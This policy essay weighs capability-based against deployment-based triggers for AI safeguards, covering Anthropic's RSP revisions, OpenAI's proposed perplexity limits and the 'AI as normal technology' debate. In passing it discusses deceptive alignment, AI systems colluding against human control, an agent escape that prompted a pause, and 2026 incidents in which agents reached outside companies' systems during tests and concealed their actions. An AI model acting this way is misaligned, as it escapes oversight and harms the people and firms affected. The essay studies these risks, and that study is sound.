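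Karnofsky's defense of this argument concentrates on severity. He looked for tripwires, meaning AI abilities that, without safeguards, would have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or a smaller but real chance of causing one costing more than $100 billion. The possible damage must stay that high even after people have seen the ability and taken countermeasures, which is why he excludes fraud. His six candidates include helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, greatly speeding up the discovery of software flaws, and automating AI research.

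Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said that AI is advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. He made the comment in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published with the report's 2026 edition, and gave the spying campaign that used Claude Code as an example. He thinks policymakers now have to act, but he does not ask them to act on theory alone. He said researchers now have empirical evidence for several concerns that were only theoretical until the past year.

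A dangerous model can spread before any customer uses it, because someone can steal or leak it from the developer. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model as a precedent. It adds that removing a model's safety training can cost as little as $200, so a reassuring test result may not hold for a modified copy. CFG wants governments to decide which systems are too risky before anyone builds them.

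The journalist Derek Thompson worries about AI abilities that nobody has thought to test for. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) contrasts AI that could improve itself with cars, which changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets. According to a reply by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Thompson thinks AI's risks are unknown even to its developers, and that this justifies "extraordinary" government action, including restrictions on what companies can release. They complain that he leaves the restrictions vague.

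Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) add in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments that wait for evidence may never get it. They were answering people such as California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Companies decide what outsiders learn about their systems. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings.

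Casper and colleagues also recall that tobacco and fossil fuel companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more research. That history is a reason to ask who benefits from a demand for proof, but it cannot show that a particular demand is unreasonable.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong forms. The best-known weak form is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A strong form forbids a risky activity until its backers have shown that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists drew up in 1998, is closer to the strong form because it places the burden of proof on those who want to carry out the activity.

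The two forms can lead to opposite decisions about the same agent. In the earlier worked example, a clean test result still left a 1.3 percent chance that the agent posed a serious risk. Read strictly, the strong form would forbid the release. The weak form would allow it unless a further safeguard was worth its cost, but it does not specify how much evidence should trigger that safeguard.

Karnofsky's tripwires are closer to the weak form, though he asks for burdensome safeguards. He says that, in principle, the reduction in expected damage should outweigh a safeguard's expense and other downsides, including any delay to useful applications. He also argues that AI companies should not wait for a thorough analysis before committing to safeguards, since they do not wait for one before building more powerful systems. This is a fair objection to a double standard, but it supports committing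 early more than it supports any particular tripwire.

Casper and colleagues think the evidence required depends on the kind of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules limit how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence at low cost.

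They list 15 rules and institutions of this kind, including registration of the largest models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one. Several of the rules require companies to write their risks down, which lawyers often advise them not to do. They answer the complaint that such rules would lead to stricter ones by arguing that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers.

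This concession narrows the dispute. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, one of the papers they criticise, requires strong evidence only for "highly committal" policy. Both sides could therefore accept a duty to test and report now, though they would still disagree about when a test result should stop a release.

### When precaution is risky too

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids both action and inaction. Regulation creates its own risks, so a principle that prohibits every unproven risk also prohibits the regulation. The principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

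A rule against taking any serious risk would have forbidden both releasing Claude Mythos Preview to everyone and withholding it from everyone. Release would have helped criminals break into companies, while withholding it would have left defenders unaware of thousands of flaws that someone else's model might soon find. Kapoor and Narayanan give an older example. The American government restricted exports of encryption software, partly for fear that criminals would use it to hide their activities, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The same technology later secured online banking and shopping.

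Supporters of acting on capability evidence can reply that Sunstein's objection defeats only the strong form of the precautionary principle. He accepts the weak form, and he supports a narrower principle of guarding against the worst outcome when nobody can estimate the probability of a potential catastrophe. Karnofsky's version already accounts for the downsides of delay. The restricted release of Mythos Preview also shows that there are options between full release and no release.

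Sunstein's problem returns, however, if people believe that both pausing and not pausing could lead to catastrophe. Someone who thinks a pause would let a reckless competitor or a hostile state take the lead can use the principle to argue against pausing. The premises about severity and slow institutions do not settle that disagreement, because they apply to both dangers.

Kapoor and Narayanan leave room for precaution, but they want a stronger justification for a measure the more it rests on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal government. They also expect demands for control to keep growing unless supporters of restrictions state their limits, such as whether they would also ban models with published weights or require approval for every release. If-then commitments partly address this concern. Thompson's argument cannot be limited in the same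 way, because nobody can write a tripwire for an ability they have not imagined.

### Acting without proof in May 2025

The stricter safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025 are a good test of the weak form. The threshold for requiring them was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell far enough below this threshold to need only ordinary safeguards. But it had improved on some related tasks, so Anthropic decided to apply the stricter safeguards to its next top model whether or not tests showed a need. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to have to improve them through use.

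Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on several tasks related to weapons, and some outside testers said it performed differently from any model they had tried. These results did not establish that the model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic was still investigating when it released the model. The company acted because it could not rule the risk out.

The main safeguard was a set of filters that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of harmful content, at first only content about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid people who found ways around the filters, and it limited how much data could leave its systems, which makes the model's weights harder to steal. The drawbacks were modest. The filters need some extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests, though vetted organisations can get exemptions. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards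 if it later found that the model did not need them.

So the trigger led Anthropic to act on weak evidence. Anthropic put the burden of proof on safety, as the strong principle demands, but it chose a narrow, reversible response and still sold the model. It later wrote that its policy had pushed it to build better filters and that the costs to the company had been reasonable. OpenAI followed the same pattern with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Neither case shows what a company would do if the only adequate safeguard were to withhold a profitable model.

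Critics of early triggers also worry that false alarms erode trust. In the worked example, 83 percent of the test's alarms were false. If decision-makers tired of these and ignored half of all the test's alarms, relying on the test would be better than waiting for incidents only if the possible loss exceeded about 21 times the cost of the safeguards, up from 9.1 times.

One reply is that an automatic safeguard does not depend on anyone's trust in a particular alarm. Anthropic's policy and earlier decision called for its filters, so they started without a new public debate. It also helps to describe a precaution honestly, as Anthropic did when it said that the safeguards might prove unnecessary. But an alarm meant to get governments to act does depend on trust, and Anthropic's ambiguous biology results gave it little to persuade them with. The problem there was failing to build trust, which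 is slightly different from losing it through false alarms.

### The pause commitment Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. On 24 February, the company published a new version without that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet.

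Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also cited ambiguous test results, political opposition to regulation, and future safeguards that it could not build alone. One was security strong enough to stop the most capable government hackers, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible".

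Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It moved some stronger ones, such as protecting model weights from state-level attackers, to a list of industry-wide recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone. It replaced the pause commitment with a promise to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

The old commitment was also weaker than it looked. The first policy, in 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version widened this exception to let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. Even so, thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. One board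 member defended the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, but the purpose of a binding trigger is to constrain a company in that way.

Competition weakens the case for acting on a trigger because a company that acts alone bears the full cost of its action but prevents only part of the harm. If four developers sell equally dangerous models, each responsible for a quarter of the expected harm, one developer's pause prevents at most a quarter of it, and less if customers switch to the other three. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the possible harm, relative to the cost, is at least four times as large as it would need to be if all four paused together.

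The change also supports the objection that thresholds get moved. Under the old policy, once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to present a case that it had reduced risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund explain that the new version drops this step and keeps only the higher threshold, which depends on AI doubling the pace of progress. In an earlier example, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* notes that the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having publicly defined the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked.

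Defenders of triggers answer that early thresholds are educated guesses, which people should correct as they learn. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, had made the same point in his paper on tripwires, and Williams and Freund welcome continued revision. Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy in April and May 2026. But a revision deserves more suspicion when the company is close to the threshold and would save money by moving it. Anthropic says its models had clearly approached some of its thresholds by then.

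The company also admitted that expensive responses had distorted its incentives. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced it to pause, so it had a reason not to. When the evidence is ambiguous, a company can keep deciding that the threshold is still some way off, which is a more ordinary way to game a trigger than rigging a test.

Williams and Freund conclude that openly dropping the commitment was better than keeping it and using the exception. But they still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic believed its own warnings. A report that describes the risk as unacceptable while the company carries on will not have the same effect.

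Anthropic changed its pause commitment before it had to apply it, so the commitment was never tested. This is strong evidence that one company can undo its own trigger, but weaker evidence about what Anthropic would have done if it had reached the threshold. OpenAI's short pause in September 2026 shows that some pauses are possible despite competition.

### Shared limits and what to measure

If a single company cannot stop on its own, a natural remedy is for all of them to accept the same limit. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin,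 2026) summarises their two principles: limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Lower perplexity means better prediction. At each step, the model assigns a probability p to the token, or piece of text, that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

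A limit on general progress could help with Thompson's worry about unforeseen abilities because, unlike a tripwire, it does not have to specify an ability. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining and accounts for much of what recent models can do. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, includes his comparison of four OpenAI models. Lorica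 (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Close to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | Close to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Close to GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was the more capable model. It would also have treated GPT-4o and o3 almost alike, despite a 22-point gap between them.

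Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure by training models to have a higher loss without making them less capable. For example, a developer could train its model to put 2 percent of its probability on a meaningless token in every prediction. This would raise the loss by −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, the full width of the range that concerns Pachocki. The developer could then block that token when customers use the model, without making the model any less useful to them.

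An auditor who read the training code would catch this trick. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a similar example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* of a model that never outputs the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity. They expect auditors to notice egregious cases and suggest extra training to draw out abilities that a company has hidden. Changes with a legitimate purpose, such as a new training objective, would be harder to judge because it may be unclear whether they count as gaming.

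Honestly reported figures can also mislead. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. As an invented example, suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 per token and uses 1.3 tokens per word, while another has a loss of 0.70 and uses 1.6. The second model would look closer to the limit even though it predicts text less well, with a loss per word of 1.12 compared with the first model's 1.04. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily with a shared set of test data.

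The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore increase the risk it was meant to contain, which is an example of Sunstein's objection.

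Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. The limit would slow development somewhat, and developers could improve the standard later. They concede that reinforcement learning alone might make existing models superhuman at AI research. They also warn that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, so progress could jump if someone broke or relaxed it. They would therefore prefer to restrict research on those methods too.

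Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic suggests that outsiders could hardly check the last of these.

The proposals are not yet binding. Constantin notes that OpenAI does not specify in its post where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. OpenAI does cite the September pause as proof that it will accept a competitive disadvantage, but an escape triggered that pause, and no capability limit was involved. Governments could fill some of these gaps before anyone agrees on how dangerous the next model will be. They could require developers to report loss and fully trained ability to an independent auditor, which would be a process rule in Casper and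 colleagues' sense. Without a requirement like this, no developer could tell whether its rivals were keeping to a shared limit.

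## The case for acting on deployment evidence

People who distrust capability thresholds can still support a duty to report, because it doesn't require agreement about how dangerous the next model will be. Two such skeptics, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that AI should be treated like other powerful general-purpose technologies, a view they call "AI as normal technology." On this view, an agent's risk depends mostly on how people use it, so evidence from use should count for more than evidence of ability.

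### Why use matters more than ability

The Knight First Amendment Institute published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. The paper uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but took decades to do it. It separates the invention of new methods, such as language models, from the products companies build with them and from people's adoption of those products. Invention can move quickly, but adoption is slower because firms have to reorganise before they benefit. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity figures. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines.

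Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It scored well in internal tests, and only its use in hospitals showed that it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so the test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

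Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender works in marketing or is trying to steal passwords, so a developer cannot make a model that writes only the harmless kind. They would put the main defences on the target's side, in email filters, browsers and staff training.

Triggers should therefore depend more on adoption than on test scores, and on what people use AI for as well as how many use it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are now old, but a trigger based on the number of users would still not distinguish occasional use from reliance.

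Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that "normal" does not mean predictable. They point to a forecast of 2026 that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. His predictions about the technology were very accurate, but those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. If that is typical, a government could know what next year's agents will be able to do and still prepare for the wrong harms.

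### Preparing before harm

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. This is different from simply waiting for harm, because most of the work has to happen in advance. For example, a hospital can restore its records after an attack only if it backed them up beforehand.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort measures by whether each would still help if AI proved far harder to control than they expect. Early warning systems, duties to report harmful events, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and incentives for defenders to use AI would help in either case. Openly released models and more competition between developers would spread defensive tools widely if AI is normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor would still pursue both, cautiously, while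 governments improve their ability to change course.

Their 2026 reply to Thompson, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, is more specific. To guard against cyberattacks, they want experts to use AI to probe the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. They also want rewards for finding flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. To guard against biological weapons, they want better screening of synthetic biology orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help. This last proposal is very close to a capability test, but its purpose is to find gaps in the defences, not to decide whether a company may release a model.

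They set a higher bar for restrictions based on anticipated harm, and raise it further if a milder measure could deal with the same risk. They rank voluntary tests before release among the less drastic restrictions and consider export controls on chips modest. A licence for every new model would be among the most drastic.

They object on practical grounds that restrictions on AI become less effective over time. Controls on nuclear weapons had some success because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that relied on restrictions would have to keep tightening them, and society would be badly exposed if they failed.

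The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview fits the estimate that restriction gains a few months at most, since a comparable open model followed about five months later. It also supports the emphasis on using that time well. Maintainers were fixing about 100 flaws a month, so a sixth month of restriction would have allowed about 100 more fixes. Twice as many people making repairs might have fixed 500 more in the original five months. But those repairs would have been less useful if Anthropic had released the model to everyone on the first day.

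Resilience also has a political weakness, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they think the American government is bad at all three. In May 2026 they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and protection for researchers, which both camps support. They warned that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures. The White House task force's October demand for incident reports partly fits this warning, because it bypassed Congress. But it followed real incidents and was aimed at the companies responsible, so it was much less drastic than the restrictions they fear.

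### Rules that produce evidence

Governments can also reduce uncertainty directly. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare some AI risks to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at about 2 percent. It was always either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk like this one "speculative" because nobody yet knows whether it is zero, but research could find out. They include catastrophic misalignment, a disaster caused by an AI system that acts against the intentions of its developer or user.

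Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations that multiply a loss by its probability when nobody has a sound basis for the probability. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI often differ by orders of magnitude. In the earlier worked example, lowering the chance that the risk was real from 5 percent to 1 percent was enough to change the best trigger. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever estimate is right.

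Policies that generate evidence usually pass this test. Researchers know very little about how criminals use AI, and the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists do not cover. Governments could fund research on criminal use and require incident reporting. They could also protect outside researchers who test a model's safeguards by trying to get past them. This testing usually breaks the developer's terms of service, so the researchers risk a ban or a lawsuit. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for such work, similar to the protection that American law gives some cybersecurity research.

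Much of this evidence concerns marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. People can also use this idea to justify delay. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. That condition might never be met, because nobody is required to produce the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to require or fund that evidence, so it is much harder to accuse them of using uncertainty to stall.

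The essays that argue for acting on deployment evidence list many things to monitor without setting a level of adoption or number of incidents that should trigger a restriction. A rule could fill this gap by, for example, requiring human approval for large payments once agents make more than a set number of irreversible payments a week without human approval. Regulators could agree on such a rule without first agreeing on how capable agents will become.

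### Small failures before large ones

Deployment evidence can prevent a disaster only if some of it appears before the disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor's position therefore depends on what they call the continuity hypothesis, that small, visible failures will come before large ones. The Flash Crash of 2010 fits this pattern. Automated trading probably contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, and new curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers that halt the market when prices move too sharply.

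In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 debate with Cotra, Narayanan says he expects progress to be gradual by default. His essay with Kapoor gives the reason, which is that organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable at minor ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan also thinks continuity is partly a choice, since well-designed research can reveal a danger in stages.

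Narayanan also gave a weaker reason. He said that without continuity, the case for costly precautions starts to resemble a case for preparing in case aliens land tomorrow. That explains why a policymaker would want the continuity hypothesis to be true, but it isn't evidence for the hypothesis. It does support the more limited demand that anyone who wants a costly restriction should name something observable that would show the danger growing. If-then commitments partly meet that demand, though Narayanan wants a measure tied to the real world and not only to abstract capability.

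A simple model shows how the hypothesis could fail. Suppose small failures happen k times as often as disasters of the same kind, all of them independently, and people notice a share d of the small ones. The chance that someone notices a small failure before the first disaster is then

kd / (kd + 1)

If disasters happen once every ten years on average, the chance that none occurs in the year after the warning is e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent. The figures in the table are invented.

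| Situation | Small failures per disaster (k) | Share noticed (d) | Chance of a warning | Chance of a warning and a year to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small failures, half of them noticed | 20 | 50% | 91% | 82% |
| Few small failures | 1 | 50% | 33% | 30% |
| Most small failures stay hidden | 20 | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Use doubles every two months after the warning | 20 | 50% | 91% | 20% |

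In the last row, the risk of disaster rises with use, so a year after the warning it is 64 times as high.

"Small" is also relative. Thompson lists an early period of chaotic safety as a normal feature of new technology, citing American coal mining and meatpacking. Even if AI follows this pattern, many people could be hurt before adequate rules are in place.

### When the first failure is the disaster

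Some harms may not happen on a small scale first, as in the second row of the table. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine a randomised trial showing that AI could talk ordinary high school students through making smallpox. He hoped earlier tests would have shown the danger approaching, and he would rather control the materials than stop AI development. When she pressed him, he accepted that some version of a pause could be justified, but only if the evidence were compelling and the pause kept the ability from attackers. A pause could not do that if open models were as good as closed ones.

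This concession matters because the signal in Cotra's example is a capability test, and nobody has been harmed yet. For this kind of risk, the two sides have similar triggers. Narayanan's condition about open models would be hard to meet, though, because these models now lag closed ones by only a few months in cyber tasks. A pause that did not bind open-model developers would gain little more than those few months.

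The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* criticizes the idea of speculative risk. The group, which expects AI to advance very quickly, draws a comparison with the debate over COVID-19 in early March 2020. Some people saw exponential growth and expected a pandemic. Others pointed out that this forecast required unproven assumptions and that such disasters are rare. The group objects that people who are very uncertain about a danger often act as if they were certain of safety. It also doubts that speculative risks are a separate category. Narayanan and Kapoor give nuclear war as an example of a risk that is not speculative, but two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

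The second objection is sound, since a factor of ten is hardly a firm basis for calculation either. The first is only partly fair. Narayanan and Kapoor want research into speculative risks, and the biological defences they recommend would work against attackers who never used AI. But the comparison does show that research can replace precaution only when there is time to finish it. Astronomers had seven years to refine their estimate of the asteroid's path, whereas governments in March 2020 had a few weeks at most.

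### Failures that stay hidden

An agent might also conceal its own failures. Researchers call it deceptive alignment when a system behaves well during testing and causes harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. Developers can examine a model's internals, and better AI also helps them detect deception. Narayanan told Cotra that if a disaster came without warning, the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough of the right kinds of measurement.

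That answer makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because anyone can blame a surprise on poor measurement afterward. It is more useful as advice, since in the table, raising the share of small failures that people notice from 5 to 50 percent raises the chance of a warning from 50 to 91 percent. There is much room for improvement, as Anthropic took at least six months to find the January 2026 incident.

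People can also see a failure without agreeing on what caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Research on the harms of social media is still inconclusive after many years, and regulators have been slow to act. Some agent failures, such as a payment to the wrong account, will resemble vehicle failures. Others may be more like the harms of social media, for example if thousands of agents gradually pushed up prices in a market.

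Narayanan argues that restricting models can hide small failures too. If weak models spread first, defenders can learn from weak attacks, but if a restriction holds until a very strong model leaks, the first attack they face is severe. Cotra answers that this holds only if defence can keep pace with attack. She argues that if powerful AI systems worked together against human control, people could not count on some of them to keep the others in check.

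### Fast adopters and attackers

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warned in 2025 that rapid adoption was dangerous because regulators might be unable to step in until it was too late, but they had not yet seen it in consequential tasks. The AI Futures Project replied that they were looking at the most cautious institutions, when the least cautious users determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but doctors and legal professionals were using AI without waiting for a committee to approve it. One study found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

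Narayanan and Kapoor partly address this by distinguishing use from reliance. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan, for example, still makes the decision. But people can come to rely more on a tool even if the number of users stays the same. Usage data on agents suggests that they do, since experienced users approve fewer actions individually.

Regulators can also no longer assume that consumer agents will spread slowly, because people signed up for Meta's agent Muse so quickly. In 2025 Narayanan told Cotra that a general-purpose assistant would be a big shift if it could send emails and book flights and worked well enough that people wanted it. The sign-ups do not prove that Muse works that well.

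Even if the continuity hypothesis is true, gradual change could still be too fast for governments to respond in time. The AI Futures Project illustrates this by noting that the face of Mount Everest is continuous, but nobody would want to ski down it. In the last row of the table, fast growth leaves the chance of a warning at 91 percent, because small failures and disasters both become more common. But the chance of also having a year to respond falls from 82 to 20 percent.

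Slow adoption offers even less protection against deliberate attacks. In their reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. For misuse, their argument depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They note that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws, and that these tools were free to everyone and became a core part of defence. Still, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites in the early days of the internet, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default.

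In 2025, Narayanan said that if attackers gained more than defenders as AI improved, he would accept that some level of capability might call for brakes, but he saw no such evidence in any field. He wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders to measure the balance. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran one that ended in 2016, and as far as he knew nobody had repeated it. Such a contest would give governments a trigger tied more closely to harm than a test of attack skills alone, without waiting for a real victim.

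### The September 2026 revision

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, written after the summer's incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, before wide deployment. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

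The first two admissions weaken the mechanism behind the continuity hypothesis. The paperclip robot has to prove itself before anyone trusts it with something important, but the agents in the 2026 incidents reached the systems of outside companies during capability tests, when nobody had decided they were reliable enough for such access. Deployment evidence therefore has to include what happens inside a developer's organization from the moment an agent can use tools.

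The third admission changes their advice. They still aren't sure that AI will tip the balance towards attackers, but they now think it might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, and that this justifies urgent action. They are calling for action on anticipated harm, but the action they want is to strengthen defenders, and they still prefer to deal with specific risks one at a time. They also want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. In 2025 they were less supportive of liability because causes are hard to prove and fear of lawsuits can hold back useful technology. Companies become liable only after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying for damage can make them more careful beforehand. This incentive is weaker when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth.

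Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless read the incidents as support for continuity. The public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and it reacted fiercely. Kapoor and Narayanan give AI safety advocates some of the credit for keeping pressure on the companies.

The incidents are weaker evidence that warnings are reliable than this suggests. Small failures without a disaster would be expected if warnings were reliable, but they are also quite likely if warnings come only some of the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that incidents like these would have appeared by now in 95 percent of cases where warnings are reliable and 60 percent where they are not. The incidents would then multiply the odds that warnings are reliable by only about 1.6.

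The details are also mixed. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records and find several hidden failures, which is how continuity is supposed to work. But OpenAI's own early warning never reached the people who could have acted on it. A small failure can prevent a large one only if the person who sees it can get someone to respond.

### AI companies as the first adopters

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will come to do everything people can do, and do it better. The blogger sees no reason to think it won't and would put the burden of proof on doubters. The answer may determine what happens to jobs, but it matters less for the choice of trigger. Agents can already carry out most of a spying campaign while doing badly at tasks that need judgment, so a government does not have to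 predict whether AI will match people at everything before it acts on cyberattacks.

A more important disagreement for triggers is where AI will first have large effects. Narayanan looks at the whole economy, where hospitals, courts and other cautious institutions slow average adoption. Cotra looks for the first place where something could go badly wrong. She and the AI Futures Project worry that AI companies will use their models mainly to speed up their own research, so that the outside world sees little until the effects arrive all at once. AI companies are skilled users that face little regulation, so the usual obstacles to adoption hardly apply to them.

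Narayanan thought this unlikely in 2025, because he believed AI has to learn much of what it needs from use in the real world. But he said he would substantially change his views if there were evidence that AI systems inside these companies were working at the level of team leaders, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. He supported transparency rules that would reveal whether this was happening, and asked why anyone would push for limits on open models before securing such rules, which are a much lighter measure.

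METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic is some evidence of this kind, since it suggests that AI is already speeding up the company's own progress. It does not show that AI systems there have the authority Narayanan described, but the situation it describes is much closer to Cotra's scenario than anything outsiders could see in 2025. The assessment depended on Anthropic's voluntary cooperation, but a transparency law of the kind both Cotra and Narayanan support could give governments the same information about every leading developer.
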